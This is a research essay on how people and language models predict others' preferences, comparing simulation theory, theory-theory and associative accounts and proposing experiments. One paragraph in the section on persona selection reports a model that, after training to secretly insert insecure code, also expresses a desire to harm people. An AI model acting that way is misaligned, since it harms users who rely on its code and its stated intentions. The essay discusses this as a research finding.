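The third step can go wrong. If Ruth's knowledge that the bus is cancelled gets into the simulation, her decision-making system will choose the café, and she will predict that the man goes inside. This is a quarantine failure, in which one's own beliefs or desires get into the simulation of someone else. Similarly, if Ruth badly wants a coffee, she may predict that the man will go in for coffee even if she knows he has just had one.

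Setting aside one's own states takes effort, so simulation theory predicts that people will often make egocentric mistakes. They do, and Goldman counts this as evidence for his theory. The theory also fits the finding that students in a hurry projected more than those who took their time.

Projection doesn't always involve a quarantine failure, which happens only when someone has a reason to set a belief or desire aside and doesn't. In the second step, Ruth assumed the man shared her taste for warmth because she knew nothing about his likings. The process is supposed to use her own likings as a default when information is missing. Forgetting that he can't see her phone, however, is a quarantine failure.

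Simulation should also produce the reverse of egocentric mistakes, so a theory that explains only egocentric ones is incomplete. In *Under Influence*, de Vignemont and Mercier (2016) argue that if people use the same mental mechanisms for themselves and others, they may mistake someone else's beliefs for their own. After simulating the man, for example, Ruth might briefly feel that the bus is still coming.

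Simulation theory predicts egocentric mistakes, but theory-theory can also explain them. The children who expected Maxi to look in the cupboard may have had an incomplete theory, and adults' theory may include the principle that other people are mostly like them. Dawes's defence of projection suggests that this principle is often reasonable.

### What it would be reasonable to do

Daniel Dennett's alternative is that people predict others by assuming they are rational, which he calls taking the intentional stance. Ruth works out what the man ought to believe, given where he is and what he can see, and what he ought to want, given his needs. She then predicts that he will do whatever would best achieve what he wants, given those beliefs.

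In this case, her prediction will probably be the same as if she had simulated him. The predictions differ when Ruth knows that she would behave unreasonably herself. If she always panics and runs for cover in the rain, simulating the man should lead her to predict that he will run to the café, but if she assumes that he is rational, she should still expect him to wait. People who use the intentional stance should also tend to overestimate how sensible others are, and they often do, though not always.

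### The argument from error

Critics of simulation theory think that some mistakes are more informative than egocentric ones. Stich and Nichols introduced what became known as the argument from error, which goes roughly as follows:

1. People who simulate someone use their own decision process, so they don't need to know how it works.
2. If this process resembles the other person's and receives the right inputs, the prediction will be correct, even if the behaviour is surprising.
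3. People make systematic mistakes about behaviour that they would probably show themselves.
4. Wrong inputs do not explain these mistakes.
5. Therefore, people don't make these predictions by simulating.

To argue for theory-theory, Stich and Nichols also assume that it and simulation theory are the only plausible explanations of mindreading. On that assumption, the predictions must come from a theory, and if they are consistently wrong, the theory must be wrong too.

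Their example for the third premise is an experiment in which participants took a test and were told that they were unusually good or bad at it. About an hour later, the researchers explained that the results were fake, but the participants went on believing what those results had suggested about their ability. Stich and Nichols described this experiment to their students and asked them to predict what the participants would say. The students were wrong more often than right, although they would probably have behaved the same way themselves. If they had been simulating the participants, they should not have needed to know about the effect to predict it.

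The psychologist Paul Harris rejects the fourth premise. The participants had believed the results for an hour, while the students heard about the results and the deception together. The students could hardly pretend to have a belief they had never been tempted to form. In Harris's view, they put the wrong inputs into a process that worked well.

Stich and Nichols (1995) tested this informally by telling a handful of students the two parts of the story separately, as Harris's objection suggests. Most still got it wrong. Stich and Nichols rely more on Bierbrauer's 1973 study of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which many participants followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Observers in Bierbrauer's study watched a re-enactment of one participant obeying to the end, then predicted what others would do. They greatly underestimated how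 many would obey, even when they had played the participant themselves.

A defender of simulation theory can still attribute failed predictions to wrong inputs. People who act out an experiment presumably know that nobody is getting hurt, and they don't feel the same pressure from the experimenter. Stich and Nichols reply that pretended inputs always differ somehow from real ones, so this defence can explain away any failure unless its supporters say in advance which differences matter. If pretended inputs are so easily wrong, it is also unclear why people predict each other correctly most of the time.

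Both sides agreed that experiments could help show whether predictions are "cognitively penetrable", meaning that they depend on what people believe about how minds work. A theory-theorist expects false beliefs about minds to cause false predictions, while in a pure simulation those beliefs should make no difference. Nichols, Stich and colleagues reported experiments designed to test this in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. By 1997, Stich and Nichols were asking defenders of offline simulation to explain the evidence that predictions are penetrable.

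### Mistakes in one direction

Saxe strengthens the argument by looking at the direction of mistakes. She compares these mistakes to those people make when drawing the path of an inner tube as it leaves a spiral waterslide. Many draw a curve, as if the tube would keep turning. If they were using a scale model of the slide, any careless errors would scatter evenly around the right answer. Errors that all go in one direction suggest a false belief about motion.

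In an experiment by Ruffman, a child and an adult saw two dishes of beads, a round one with red and green beads and a square one with yellow beads. They watched someone move a bead from the round dish into a bag, but the bead was hidden from view. Only the child knew that it was green. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, four-year-olds overwhelmingly said red.

A child who simulated the adult correctly would conclude that the adult doesn't know, and a child who failed to quarantine their own knowledge would answer "green". Neither explains why the children answered "red". Saxe explains it by saying that the children have a rule that ignorant people get things wrong. They never answered "yellow", so they were not just naming any wrong colour.

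For adults, the best example is a study by Kruger and Gilovich. Husbands and wives separately rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, then predicted their spouse's ratings. People took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouse to claim more responsibility for the good events and less for the bad. Students who didn't know the couples expected an even stronger bias.

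Wrong inputs can't easily explain these errors, because each person had just answered the same questions about the same marriage. If people had reasoned that their spouses would best remember their own contributions, their predictions should have been higher for both good and bad events. The predictions instead fit a mistaken belief that people are self-serving. They also count against the intentional stance as a complete account of mindreading, because people expected their spouses to be less fair-minded than the spouses actually were.

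*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* replies to Saxe by explaining adults' errors with a variant of the wrong-inputs defence. It explains the children's answers by their limited capacity to process information, but limited capacity doesn't by itself explain why they chose red over green. Saxe demands more generally that simulation theorists explain why the inputs are wrong in one particular way. If they answer that people's beliefs about minds affect the inputs, they have added a theory to the simulation.

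Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to the predictions that people get wrong in this way. Saxe accepts that simulation theory easily explains the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to assume that others know what they themselves know. The two kinds of mistake may well come from different processes.

### Combining the two theories

Most researchers now accept some hybrid of the two theories. Nichols and Stich proposed in their 2003 book, *Mindreading*, that people mainly rely on a theory but also simulate. Goldman and Heal give simulation the larger role, with theory filling the gaps. Saxe suggests that people might use a theory to work out which of their own beliefs to change before they simulate.

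Stich and Nichols had already allowed for some simulation in 1995. To predict whom her husband would name as the third US president, Ruth will probably answer the question herself and assume that he would say the same. She might also use her own reasoning to predict someone else's. If she is told that Sven believes both that all Italians like pasta and that Maria is Italian, she can infer that Maria likes pasta and attribute that conclusion to Sven, without believing it herself. Stich and Nichols found the first process very plausible and were undecided about the second. They remained sceptical only about the claim that people use their decision-making system offline to predict what others will do.

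In their 2003 book *Mindreading*, Nichols and Stich proposed that people probably simulate other minds where their predictions are accurate and use a theory where they are not. Saxe disagrees, and her objection seems right. People keep simplified theories because those theories usually work, so a correct prediction could come from either simulation or a theory.

### The threat of collapse

A different objection is that simulation theory is really a form of theory-theory. Dennett imagines being a suspension bridge and wondering what he will do when the wind blows. His answer depends on what he knows about bridges. He argues that when he imagines having someone else's beliefs, the result should also depend on what he knows about people.

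Heal and Goldman replied that people, unlike bridges, are very like the person trying to understand them. Ruth doesn't need a theory of how the man makes decisions, because she can make a similar decision in a similar way. Frank Jackson answered that she would then have to assume that he is like her, which is itself a piece of theory. A simulation theorist can respond that the simulation works if the two of them are alike, whether or not Ruth believes they are. This explains how a simulation can succeed without adjustment, but not how Ruth would know what to adjust for someone unlike her. For that, she probably does need some information about people.

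The harder version of the objection concerns tacit knowledge, which guides people even though they can't state it. Suppose a person tacitly knows a principle whenever a single mechanism in their mind produces all the predictions that follow from it. Ruth's decision-making system turns beliefs and desires into decisions. If she also uses it to predict other people, it will produce the predictions that follow from the principle that people do what they believe will get them what they want. By this definition, she tacitly knows the principle, so simulating is one way of having a theory.

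Stich and Nichols (1992) discuss a suggestion from the philosopher Jerry Fodor that the decision-making system might itself work by consulting an internal theory of decision. Anyone who used the system offline would then be both simulating and using a theory. To keep the two accounts distinct, Stich and Nichols say that theory-theory is right if people predict others using information stored outside the system that makes their own decisions. Simulation theory is right if people reuse that system, even if it contains a theory.

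Researchers can test the dispute when it is defined this way. If people reuse their own system to understand others, damage to that system should also impair their understanding of others. There is some evidence for this in emotion. People with Huntington's disease have difficulty both experiencing disgust and recognising it in faces, although their perception and their knowledge about disgust are intact. But they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues, which led Luca Barlassina to propose a hybrid account. None of this evidence is about preferences, and people may use a different process to guess what a stranger wants to drink.

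### Predictions about a complete stranger

Suppose the man goes into the café after all, and Ruth has to guess whether he will order tea or coffee. She prefers tea, but she has noticed that most people order coffee. She knows nothing else about him.

| Account | What Ruth should attribute | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's simulation | A preference for tea | A change in her own taste |
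| Heal's co-cognition | No particular taste, only conclusions that follow from his reasons | New reasons for choosing one drink |
| Theory-theory | A preference for coffee, if her theory includes what most people drink | A change in her beliefs about people |
| Dennett's intentional stance | A wish for something hot | A change in what it would be reasonable to want |
| Hybrid accounts | Depends on which process handles tastes | Depends on which process handles tastes |

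Goldman's account gives the clearest prediction, which is that people should project their own states most strongly onto complete strangers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people who simulate others automatically attribute their own current states to them, and adjust only when they notice a relevant difference in the person or the situation. With a complete stranger, there is little to notice. Gallagher, in *Simulation trouble*, denies that deliberate simulation is people's default way of understanding others.

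Theory-theory predicts much less, because the default guess depends on what the person's theory contains. Ruth could use what she knows about most customers, a stereotype about men of his age, or the principle that other people are like her. Theory-theory does imply that two people with the same theory and information should make the same guess. If they disagree because one likes tea and the other likes coffee, then they are simulating or their theory includes the principle that other people are like them.

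A hybrid could have different defaults for beliefs and preferences. Ruth might assume that the man knows what she knows about the weather, but use her knowledge of other customers to guess his drink. This would fit Ross and colleagues' finding that students projected their tastes less than their opinions, though people may just know more about how tastes vary than about how opinions do.

The hardest case to separate from simulation is a theory in which Ruth's own taste is one observation among many. Suppose that she has seen 20 customers, five of whom ordered tea. By the formula for justified projection, she should put the stranger's chance of preferring tea at

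(5 + 2)/(20 + 3) ≈ 30 per cent

If she preferred coffee, she should put it at 6/23, or 26 per cent, so her own taste would move the estimate by only four points. In an unadjusted simulation, her taste would decide the answer, and the 20 customers would affect it only if she used them to change the inputs. If her own taste had a large effect, that would be evidence that she wasn't using a theory that weighs observations correctly, but she could still be using a theory that gives her own case too much weight.

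## Do language models simulate users, apply a theory, or do neither?

Simulation theory says that people work out what others want by consulting their own preferences. The evidence that language models do this with users is weak. If they did, they would project their own tastes onto users. Language models can also simulate people by writing what a nervous job applicant or a medieval monk might say, but this ability does not show that they consult their own preferences, and it would not make them project their own tastes.

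### Authors and characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. In one of its examples, a network without chat training writes about Linda, who asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. He gives her a lukewarm one. According to the paper, writing this requires modeling what both characters want and know.

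The persona selection model is the hypothesis that later training leaves this ability in place and refines one character, the assistant. It would explain why a model trained to slip insecure code into its answers also starts to express a desire to harm people, and why this doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training changes how the model represents the assistant, because a programmer who secretly adds security holes is probably malicious, while one who adds them on request is only following instructions.

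On this account, the user is also a character. The network could infer what the user wants the way it infers what Linda's colleague wants, from text about people in similar situations. The assistant's own tastes need not affect this inference, just as a novelist who hates coffee can write about someone who orders it. Simulation in Goldman's sense is narrower, because it requires the process that produces the assistant's own choice to also produce the guess about the user.

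The persona selection model doesn't rule out projection. People project their own preferences onto strangers, and if the network builds the assistant from human characters, it may copy this mistake. A faithful portrayal of a helpful person would then include some projection, even if the network never used the assistant's decision process to predict the user.

### Leaks between characters

A network has to learn from text that each character in a story knows only part of what the author knows. Text is misleading on this point because writers mostly mention facts that matter later. Suppose a story mentions that the bus is cancelled and then introduces a man at the stop who hasn't heard. In real life his words would depend only on what he knows, but in the story the cancellation probably affects what he says next, since the writer is likely to be setting up a joke or a disappointment. A network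 will therefore predict his words better if it uses a fact that he doesn't know.

Training a model to be an assistant could weaken the boundary further. If developers reward the assistant for answering whenever the network contains the answer, the network learns to represent the assistant as knowing everything the network contains. If the assistants in most training conversations understand the request correctly right away, the network may also learn to treat its guess about a user's aim as a fact. When a user asks for a web page, the assistant might then build it with the most popular framework without mentioning that there were other options.

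This argument is speculative, and developers also train models to admit ignorance, which should reduce the effect. The argument is a better explanation of why models attribute their own knowledge to users than of why they attribute their own tastes to them.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the assistant's next task. Heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the network had to continue the user's words, not the assistant's. It gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. The experiment had 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the assistant liked with each of five it disliked, and swapping heads and tails. Across these versions, the network generally gave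 a higher probability to the result the assistant would prefer. Before its training as an assistant, the same network had typically given each result about 50 per cent.

One proposed explanation is "persona leakage", in which the assistant's traits affect text that isn't in its voice. Another is that the network has learned to predict stories that turn out as the assistant would want. A simpler possible explanation for the poisoning example is that training taught the network to avoid harmful text regardless of who is writing. The same page reports that Claude changes the subject when given the start of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a conversation.

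The result shows that training the assistant can change what the network writes on the user's behalf, which is one way the assistant's preferences could affect a guess about what the user wants. In this experiment, however, the network did not attribute a preference to the user, because the coin determined the task.

### Can a model consult its own choices?

To simulate a user in Goldman's sense, a model would need access to its own dispositions, so that it could find out what it would choose in the user's position. It would have to use those dispositions offline, letting its own choice inform its guess about the user without simply giving that choice as its reply. It would also have to quarantine any of its own tastes that didn't fit the user, so that they didn't affect the guess.

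A network's access to its own workings is hard to define, because the same weights produce everything it writes. A model simulates a user only if the particular computations behind its own choice also produce its guess about the user. Testing whether models can predict their own behaviour is easier, and success would show that they have some access to information about it.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour and found that they predicted it better than other models with the same information did. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a model could do this by simulating its own forward pass, the computation that produces each token. They don't count such simulation as strict introspection, but it is close to what Goldman describes.

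*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without such fine-tuning. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its own reply, such as the fifth, without writing the reply first. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did.

In another task, the researchers had a model reason about each ethical dilemma ten times and recorded which option it favoured. They then had it answer without reasoning, either by choosing an option or by predicting what it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the decisions it reached after reasoning than its immediate choices were.

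This looks like offline use, since the model estimates the result of a decision process without going through it. However, the request for a prediction may just have made the model process the dilemma more carefully. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that the request spread attention more evenly over the text, and they suggest that this leads to a broader analysis. A request to predict what a thoughtful stranger would decide might have the same effect.

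They also show that a model can learn to predict itself by simple association. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its reply to each of 500 questions with a randomly chosen word. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although that question never appeared in the training data. They limited its answers to the 50 possible words. The model had learned to link a prompt to a word, so it could give the same word when asked about its own reply.

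### Introspection or a sense that something is odd?

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness* (2025) made a stronger claim about models' access to their own internal states. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their minds, and in some trials added a pattern representing a concept to their activations. The models could sometimes tell that this had happened.

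Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were only detecting that something was unusual. They couldn't test the same Claude model, so they repeated the experiment with open models and added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected some of the real injections and raised few false alarms, and Llama did considerably better than Claude. But both models also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

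The same paper challenges experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better, so a model's success at predicting the labels does not prove that it was examining itself. Garg similarly found that the wording of a conversation could explain the accuracy of probes for a user's age.

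These results weaken the case for introspection more than the case for simulation. Goldman's account includes an introspective step, but a network might use the result of its own decision process directly in its guess without being able to report on that process. The confusion between prompts and injections may matter more for quarantine, because a model can set its own taste aside only if it distinguishes that taste from one the conversation suggested. It might do this without being able to report it.

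### Models that understand others better than themselves

If language models understood others by extrapolating from themselves, we would expect them to understand themselves at least as well. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) found that models that had to answer without reasoning understood themselves less well than they understood others.

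The test is a game between two teams of two. The model reads a story in which it, its teammate and their opponents enter and leave a room while objects move between a bag, a box and a basket. It is then told which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can tell someone what is in the container, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking loses half a point, and passing loses nothing. For example, the model should tell a teammate who has missed a change, but pass if the teammate already knows what is in the container.

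Ackerman tested 28 models. Without reasoning, the most recent ones did as well as people at judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at judging when it might lack knowledge itself. The table gives average scores without reasoning for models that had succeeded on at least some of the tasks. A model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50 per cent.

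| What the model has to distinguish | Ordinary story (%) | Players' knowledge listed for the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53 | 92 |
| Whether its teammate knows them | 89 | 98 |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64 | 97 |
| Whether it is dealing with a teammate or an opponent | 61 | 77 |

The models mostly chose the right action when the prompt listed what everyone knew, so they evidently understood the rules. Direct questions about the ordinary stories showed a similar contrast. The models were right 95 per cent of the time about whether the teammate knew the contents, but 61.5 per cent of the time about whether they themselves did.

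This makes it unlikely that models judge what others know by first working out what they would know themselves. But the tasks also differ in what the story can include. It describes what the teammate misses, but it can't describe what the model's own character misses, so the model has to realise that something might have happened while its character was out of the room. Models may have trouble with events that a text leaves out, whoever missed them.

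The result also applies only to knowledge, and Ackerman leaves open whether it extends to desires. A model could be poor at recognising its own ignorance but still use its own taste in food to guess a user's. When models could reason in writing, the best ones were almost perfect at all the tasks, including the one about themselves.

### What a theory would have to get right

A theory of mind, in the strict sense, is a single set of principles that can be applied to any subject, both to predict actions from beliefs and desires and to infer beliefs and desires from actions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for such a theory in the version of GPT-4o available in late 2024.

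In the study's main setting, a man stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. He has beliefs about which fruit each contains, and he likes or dislikes apples and oranges. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open for all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his tastes and the real contents. Its predictions agreed best with a program that took account of beliefs, desires and effort. The setting is easy because the program predicts that he will open the nearby box in 85 per cent of cases, but GPT-4o also correctly predicted that he would walk to the basket in some of the others.

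The researchers then replaced the fruit with film genres and the containers with two screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each combination in the first setting had an exact counterpart in the second, so a model with a general theory should have given similar answers in both.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| Beliefs, from desires and an action | 0.78 |
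| An action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from an action | 0.39 |
| Desires, from beliefs and an action | 0.18 |

GPT-4o was least consistent at inferring desires, the ability an assistant most needs when interpreting what a user does. However, the fruit and film settings are equivalent only if people treat them alike. Fifty steps is a short walk for a favourite fruit, while 85 extra minutes is a long wait for a film. A model might also assume that most people like both apples and oranges but that tastes in films vary. A model applying one coherent theory could therefore give different answers in the two settings because its starting assumptions differ, though a correlation as low as 0.18 would still be surprising.

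Muchovej and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences were consistent with each other within each setting. Suppose a model predicts that someone who likes only oranges will cross the room 90 per cent of the time, and someone who likes both fruits 5 per cent of the time. If the man crosses the room, then by Bayes' rule the odds that he likes only oranges rather than both fruits should rise by a factor of 90/5 = 18. GPT-4o's inferences generally did not match the ones implied by its own predictions.

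In a more lenient test, GPT-4o was given the beliefs or desires it had inferred and only had to predict the action that had occurred. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that it did so in 81 to 89 per cent of cases in the film setting. A model that ignored the action when making its inferences would succeed only half the time, because each situation appears once with each action. The later paper's claim that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are "unrelated" is therefore too strong.

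The results are good evidence that GPT-4o had no unified theory of the kind the researchers describe. They are weaker evidence about whether it had a rough one, because the researchers compared it with an ideal theory. People's own predictions and inferences might not fit together perfectly either. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and the researchers read its answers from token probabilities, so it could not reason before answering.

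### Predicting an opponent

Newer models can adapt to how someone else thinks, at least in simple games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on mentalization, defined as inferring others' beliefs and intentions and using them to guide one's own choices.

In one game, based on rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that reasoned at one of three levels. A level-0 program doesn't reason about the other player, a level-1 program predicts the other player's move, and a level-2 program takes into account that the other player may be predicting its own move. The best strategy is to reason exactly one level above the opponent. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs, and it did better as they became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. Its choices suggested that it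 came to reason one level above each program, whereas people's choices showed this clearly only against the level-0 program.

This is better evidence of a general ability to model others than anything GPT-4o produced, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 used a theory or simulated its opponents. GPT-5 could have inferred a rule from an opponent's past moves, or it could have worked out what it would do in the opponent's place and then chosen the move that beats that one. The researchers infer strategies by fitting mathematical models to the choices, and different processes can produce the same choices.

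The games also don't require a player to guess the opponent's preferences, which an assistant must do with an unknown user. The rules specify what the opponent gains from each outcome, so the player only has to predict the opponent's strategy.

### When a prompt improves the score

Some researchers have tried to make models simulate people by asking them to take another person's perspective. In 2023, Wilf and colleagues introduced a two-step prompt inspired by simulation theory. The model first picks out the events in a story that a character knows about, then answers a question about the character using only those events. This improved the scores of models available at the time on questions about false beliefs.

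The improvement doesn't show that the models simulated anyone. If a story says that Maxi's chocolate was moved to the cupboard while he was out, the first step removes that sentence. The remaining text says the chocolate is in the box, so a model can answer correctly by reporting that location, without imagining being Maxi. The shorter story would also make the task easier for a system that applied a theory or one that only matched patterns in text.

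A game in the study by Sohail and colleagues shows that a better score doesn't necessarily reflect a better understanding of someone else. In each of 150 rounds, the model, playing an employee, chooses whether to work or shirk, and a program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. In one condition, the model had to predict the employer's choice, and the best response to that prediction became its move.

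| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

People averaged about 27, and GPT-5 averaged 26.6 with the ordinary prompt. Sohail and colleagues conclude that predicting first made the models reason more strategically. But Gemini's payoff rose by more than 50% even though its predictions were worse than guessing, so it can't have gained by understanding the employer.

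A more likely explanation is that the prompt made the models less predictable. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds, so an employer that learns from experience had good reason to inspect. When DeepSeek had to predict the employer's move first, it worked in 40 per cent of rounds. The prompt also made the models look more strategic by design, since every move was a response to a predicted one. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the same kind of prompt did not significantly change DeepSeek's overall score, and its choices fit a simpler strategy than before.

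### Learned associations

A model may answer from learned associations between contexts and preferences, without simulating users or applying a theory about them. If most replies to requests for a quick dinner in its training text suggest pasta, it may suggest pasta too, without representing what this user wants or what it would choose for itself.

Several results in earlier sections fit this account. Dialect changed OLMo 2's answers, although the model never inferred from it that the user was Black. When researchers assigned Claude a choice about the term paper, it estimated that 60 per cent of its peers would make the same choice, whichever one it had been assigned. In Ackerman's game, models without reasoning tended to tell the answering player what was in the container even when that player was an opponent. Ackerman suggests that they may be relying on "memorized stimulus-response mappings",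 in this case perhaps a link between someone needing an answer and supplying it.

Some models, however, do seem to have kept track of who knew what. Adding irrelevant events to the stories had little consistent effect on the models that could judge others' knowledge, but adding changes in what the characters knew made those models less accurate. The edits that changed Gemma's flight recommendations also suggest that the model represented the user's preferences, though only after researchers had fine-tuned it to act on them.

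The associative account also risks explaining too much, because a large enough set of associations could reproduce any behaviour. It is hard to distinguish from theory-theory in the broad sense, where a theory can consist of rules of thumb stored as connection strengths. The strict sense, which requires a unified theory, is more useful here because its predictions can differ from those of the associative account. A model with a unified theory should treat fruit and films alike when the costs and starting assumptions are the same, while a model with separate associations for each subject may not.

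The difference between applying a theory and relying on association is even smaller for default guesses about users. A model applying a theory needs a base rate or some other assumption about people to guess what a stranger wants, and it would have learned this from text, just as a model relying on association would. The two methods can therefore produce the same guess about a new user and differ only once the user does something that needs interpreting.

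The evidence slightly favours the view that models rely on associations when they reply quickly to users they know little about. Associations demand the least of the network, and GPT-4o was least consistent when it had to infer desires. When models can reason first, they seem to come closer to applying a theory, at least about what others know or will do next. Simulation based on the model's own choices has the least support, mostly because researchers have hardly tested it. The self-knowledge game tested knowledge rather than preferences, the fruit and film settings spelled out the person's situation, and the opponents in the games were programs with known goals. None of these experiments compared what a model would choose for itself with what it assumed an unknown user wanted.

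## Which experiments could show where a model's default comes from?

To find out where a default comes from, researchers need to measure both what a model chooses for itself and what it attributes to an unknown user on the same question. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) took only the second measurement in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They had GPT-4o make decisions for a human user about whom it knew nothing, including how many of 100 tokens (worth a tenth of a cent each) to give to a stranger. GPT-4o gave away about 49 on average, while the 300 people in the study gave away 27 of their own. GPT-4o may have acted on its own generosity, or on a general assumption that people want to share equally. The result doesn't show which, because the researchers did not ask GPT-4o what it would do with tokens of its own.

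Six experiments could help tell the candidate defaults apart. Researchers don't seem to have run any of them in full on language models, though they have run parts of most.

| Design | If the default is the model's own dispositions | If it is the base rate | If it is a stereotype | If it is a general assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare models with different tastes | Models that like an option attribute it to users more often | No link with the model's taste | No link | No link | Run on people, not on models |
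| Train in a new taste | Attributions move with the taste | No more movement than in the control | Same as base rate | Same as base rate | Training run, question about users not asked |
| Invent the items | The model's trained favourite | An even split | An even split without a cue | An even split unless one item sounds more sensible | Proposed |
| Reveal facts one at a time | Starts at the model's taste, which fades as the user proves different | Starts at the population's rate and moves to the rate among people like this | Jumps when a fact suggests a group | Moves when a fact makes the user unusual | Revision run, dissimilarity proposed |
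| Change whose preference it is | The model's taste affects user and stranger alike | Same rate for user and stranger | Follows the group each person seems to belong to | Same sensible taste for user and stranger | Run on people for two targets |
| Sort the errors | Errors fall on the model's favourite | On the majority's favourite | On the group's supposed favourite | On the safe, ordinary option | Run for knowledge and viewpoint, not preferences |

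A model that abstains would give no estimate in any of these designs, or would ask the user, until the facts settled the matter.

### Comparing models with different tastes

In the simplest design, several models answer the same questions, once for themselves and once about an unknown user. A regression then measures how closely the two sets of answers go together:

A = α_item + ρ × C + error

A is the probability a model assigns to the user preferring an option, and C is how often the model picks that option for itself. The slope ρ is the change in A per unit change in C. Each item has its own constant, the fixed effect α_item. It removes the effect of information about people's tastes on that item that all the models share, because this information raises or lowers all their attributions together.

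In a hypothetical pair of models, one picks the vegetarian dinner for itself 90 per cent of the time and puts the user's chance of wanting it at 62 per cent. The other picks it 20 per cent of the time and puts the user's chance at 48 per cent. The slope is

ρ = (0.62 − 0.48) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20

Two models would give these answers if each started from an estimate of 55 per cent and moved it a fifth of the way towards its own choice.

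The fixed effect matters because models and people like many of the same things. Suppose the two models also choose between chocolate and liquorice ice cream. The first picks chocolate 95 per cent of the time and puts the user's chance of preferring it at 90 per cent. The second picks it 85 per cent of the time and puts the user's chance at 88 per cent. The slope within this item is again 0.20, but a single line through all four points has a slope of 0.45. More than half of that apparent projection arises because nearly everyone likes chocolate.

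He and colleagues used the same kind of slope to measure how much people project onto an AI. Their participants made choices in nine problems about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, then predicted GPT-4o's average choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. The self-projection coefficient, the slope of participants' predictions on their own choices within a problem, ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the 100-token problem it was 0.35, so a participant who gave away 10 tokens more than another also expected GPT-4o to give away about 3.5 more. Both participants were predicting the same system, so GPT-4o's behaviour can't explain the difference between their predictions.

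Two of their checks would also be useful with models. Participants might have just repeated their earlier answers, so the researchers added a sharing problem with 200 tokens that nobody had faced before. Choices in the other sharing problems explained 10 to 18 per cent of the variation in predictions for this problem, while choices about gambling explained 4 per cent or less. This suggests people projected a trait, such as generosity, and not just a remembered number. The researchers also used each person's choices in related problems to correct for careless answers, which make a slope look flatter than it is. This raised the coefficient on one gambling problem from 0.37 to 0.49. Researchers could correct for a model's erratic choices in the same way.

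The main confound is a common cause. If one company's training text contains more vegetarian cooking than another's, its model may both prefer vegetarian food and have a higher estimate of how many people do. Its attributions would then match its tastes even without projection, and the fixed effect wouldn't help, because the models' knowledge differs. Researchers could ask each model what percentage of people prefer the dish and include the answer in the regression. But a model might also project when it estimates that percentage, and then the correction would remove some of the effect they were looking for.

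Models may also be too alike for this design to work well. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and compared the top fifth with passages people had highlighted for their own purposes. They measured agreement as the share of selected sentences two parties had in common, beyond what position and length would predict.

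| Pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two models (median of 153 pairs) | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of GPT-5.4 | 0.272 |

Replacing GPT-5.4 with a rival company's model changed the selection only somewhat more than rerunning GPT-5.4 did. The size of the gap between models and readers depends on the procedure, and it halved when Nakayashiki and Watanabe sampled the models' selections the same way as the readers'. Judging importance also differs from choosing dinner. Still, if models' tastes are even roughly as similar as their selections, comparing most pairs of leading models will reveal little about projection.

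Similar models require more items to compare, because the precision of a slope depends on the square of the difference between the models' own choices. The two models in the example differed by 0.7. If they had picked the vegetarian dinner 60 and 50 per cent of the time, they would have differed by 0.1, and researchers would need 49 times as many such items to measure the slope equally well. Small models are less alike (pairs of them agreed at 0.041, about the same as readers), but comparing them with large ones could also reflect differences in ability.

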